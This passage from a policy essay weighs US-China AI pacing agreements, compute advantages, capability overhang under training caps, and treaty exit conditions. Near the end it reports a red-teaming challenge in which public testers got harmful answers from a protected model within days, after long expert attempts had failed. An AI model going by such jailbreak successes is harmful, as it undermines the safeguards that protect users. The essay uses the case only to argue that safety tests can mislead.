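The last rule would restrict China far less than the similar-sounding one before it. If its lag were six months instead of nine, it wouldn't restrict China at all. The rule on growth rates favors the leader instead. If the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 70, and both double every year, the gap grows from 30 to 240 in three years.

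A ceiling that applies equally to all countries may still favour those with more chips, because they can run more copies of the permitted model and more experiments below the ceiling.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. alesziegler, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither country would accept permanent second place, so the likely outcomes are a continuing race or an equal ceiling. Japan's resentment of its naval ratio supports this view, although Japan stayed within the ratio for more than a decade.

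Washington could restrict trade with China in general, or only the chips and models that Chinese AI companies want. General trade pressure has a mixed record. The Reagan Foundation's *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation* says that exports account for nearly 20 percent of China's economy, and cites an estimate that 10 to 20 million Chinese workers depend on sales to the United States. But when American tariffs rose in April 2025, Beijing cut rare earth exports, and Washington hurried to find a way out of the dispute. A threat limited to AI inputs would expose the United States to less retaliation, but it would give Washington less leverage if China expects the controls to stay whatever it signs.

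By contrast, Anthropic says in a post on how the world might look in 2028 that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States has defended its compute advantage and tightened export controls. This is compatible with Salib's argument only if the leader eventually offers to give something up. Pressure may get a follower to negotiate, but the follower still needs a reason to prefer the deal to racing.

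Goldstein and Salib's earlier article, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), proposed that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab. Neither would have to accept second place, but both would have to share what they now try hardest to keep from each other.

Countries that refuse to join can gain from the signatories' restraint, because they face less risk from the signatories' AI and can keep developing their own. Finke expects signatories to press them to join, and thinks most states able to build frontier AI would probably agree. If one held out, it would become a bigger problem each year, because the capability level it had to reach would stay fixed.

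### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that it can, where pacing means running AI research below full speed while continuing to use existing AI. He thinks the American lead of a few months in research matters less than the American advantage in compute, which he puts at 9 to 1. Other estimates are close. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, or about 6 to 1, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at 10 to 1 and growing.

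A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

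The advantage in running AI is larger. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each puts half a unit into research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI and China has 0.5. Parrack thinks this 17-fold advantage would let the United States field several AI defenders against every attacker.

He also suggests that pacing might not slow development at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026. A lead that China can steal overnight is worth little, so time spent securing the labs could protect more of the lead than it uses up.

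One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American companies shared nine units equally, each would have 2.25, more than twice China's one unit. But if each could use only 15 percent of its share for capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean propose, it would have about 0.34 units, while a Chinese project could use China's whole unit. The compute advantage would then protect the United States only if its government could loosen the cap quickly.

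Export controls might also fail. The 9-to-1 figure is for the stock of chips in 2026, and the January rule that made H200 sales possible could reduce that ratio.

The United States might also lose its lead by failing to notice how fast China was moving. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It adds that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. This reassurance depends on American intelligence seeing Chinese progress in time, which is the same problem of detection and response as in the payoff example.

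Parrack's case is strongest if power comes from running a lot of AI, because a ninefold advantage would then be hard to overcome in a few months. It is weaker if a single model could decide the contest. RAND notes that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so China can train one with far fewer chips in total.

### Capability stored up under a limit

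A limit can stop developers from using better chips and methods but still let them acquire both. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year and methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer that broke out of the limit could train a model with 4^3 × 3^3, or 1,728, times the effective compute of the best model at signing. (Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.) The rule determines what the parties may build in the meantime.

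| Rule, after three years | Permitted effective compute | Available to a developer that breaks out | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability freeze | 1 | 1,728 | 1,728-fold |
| Fixed compute cap | 27 | 1,728 | 64-fold |
| Compute cap that doubles every year | 216 | 1,728 | 8-fold |

Breaking out of a fixed compute cap produces a smaller jump in capability than breaking out of a capability freeze, because better methods keep improving the permitted models under the cap. The jump from a rising cap is smaller still, because more of the increase happens beforehand, which helps people who need time to adapt at each stage. But a breakout ends at the same level in all three cases, so a rising cap doesn't help someone who thinks that a model at 200 would already be a catastrophe.

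These figures assume that a developer can catch up fully as soon as the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with a model in which progress resumes at its old rate, so that a three-year limit delays everything by three years and causes no jump. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If a model of GPT-4's size trained in 2018 would have been much weaker than GPT-4, then chips alone are not enough for a breakout.

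A training run of 10^28 operations will also go better if the same team managed one of 10^27 the year before, and a strict ceiling prevents anyone from getting that practice. It also deprives developers of revenue, investment and better AI research tools that would have sped up progress. A rising threshold has the drawback of giving developers recent experience with large runs, which makes the rest of the jump easier.

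Stored capability matters only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it. AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling could end:

- the law expires and nobody renews it
- the drafters' condition for lifting it comes true
- a court strikes it down
- a rival's breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it

A scare like that would be the most dangerous, because developers would be using everything they had stored up when nobody wanted to be careful. AI Impacts also thinks that time is most valuable for safety research just before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have better models to study. A sudden jump could skip that period. AI Impacts therefore recommends a gradually rising ceiling, or safety audits of large training runs, rather than a ceiling that simply expires.

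The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder". Under the group's proposals, companies would move most of their chips from research to serving customers, and could move them back if an international deal collapsed. The group therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". If a country that broke the deal expected to lose its chips, it could not count on the 64-fold jump in the table. But threatening to destroy another country's data centres could itself lead to war. Stopping the growth of the chip stock would limit the jump more safely, but it would be harder to agree on and cost the economy more.

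### When should a limit end?

Finke surveyed the exit clauses of major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None defines success, the point at which the danger has passed and the treaty can lapse. They mainly set out how a state may leave early. The START treaty of 1991, for instance, let a party withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure.

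Finke distinguishes between a condition for raising the amount of compute an AI agreement permits and a condition for ending the agreement. He grades possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully.

| Condition for relaxing | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Leaves states free | Precedent |
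|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Each condition for ending an AI limit gives somebody a reason to interfere. If the limit ends on a fixed date, companies can spend the last year preparing for that date. If it ends after a period without incidents, someone who wants to keep it can cause one. If ending it requires a joint project, any country whose membership is essential can keep the limit in force by staying out.

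Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but a government might not accept the council's answer. A technical test would be clearer, but a model could pass it and still prove unsafe later. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have loosened its limit too early.

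Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He prefers several gradual increases in the limit to a single one. Gradual increases also make sense because, if compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, lifting a fixed cap after five years would allow a 1,024-fold jump.

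A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to match the leaders, and four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. But a member that wanted to break out could use the same clause. If the others needed six months to respond, the departing member would gain a legal head start of two months, and more if it had prepared before giving notice. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. That would remove the legal head start, but in his scenario little besides damage to its reputation would stop a great power from leaving.

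### The case against any limit

The most common objection is that a limit would bind only the countries that obey it. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), argues that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and knows it is behind. It says American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure its members did not. NIPP compares this to Germany's conduct after the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also says Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments.

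China has not behaved quite as NIPP's argument predicts. When American AI companies called for pacing in September 2026, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A country eager to trap its rival in a treaty might have welcomed it. NIPP's examples are also stronger evidence against trusting a signature than against limits themselves. The Soviet Union kept to the 1972 launcher ceiling, which satellites could check, and exploited the vague parts of the text.

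The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments at least discuss pacing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both governments have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, and that talk of a race may push China into one even if it is not racing now. Both arguments require Beijing to believe that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, though they don't require trust.

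Some people who warn about China also profit from the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race, including through a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America "must win the AI war". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Sam Altman asking the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Sixteen months later he backed calls to slow down. The companies may still be right about the race, but governments should not treat their view as neutral evidence.

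A limit also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei thinks a halt would be undesirable partly for this reason, and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts that delay would harm people alive today. But he replies that anyone who admits that survival might require restraint, and still rules it out, is in effect planning to die in that case. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, wants governments to prepare now to slow or stop AI development, so that they can do so if the evidence becomes more alarming. This is a good argument for being able to stop, but it doesn't settle how much benefit to give up when the danger is uncertain. A ban lasting decades would give up far more than a wait of a few months.

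Leicht gives opponents of regulation a more practical reason to accept pacing. If AI advances faster than politicians can tolerate, they may ban new models or take control of the labs, so a moderate speed limit could protect the industry from much harsher measures. He also thinks Congress and the White House no longer accept competition with China as reason enough to do nothing.

Critics also fear that limits would protect the companies already ahead. A rule that exempts existing models or requires expensive audits does favour large companies over newcomers. But AI Impacts warns that a cap on training compute can use up the leader's advantage over other large companies and let more labs reach the frontier, which could make competition harder to control. Carlsmith worries more about power at the level of states. An international body that approved each new step in AI would probably have to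 share algorithms among its members and concentrate development in fewer places, which would make whoever controlled those places very powerful.
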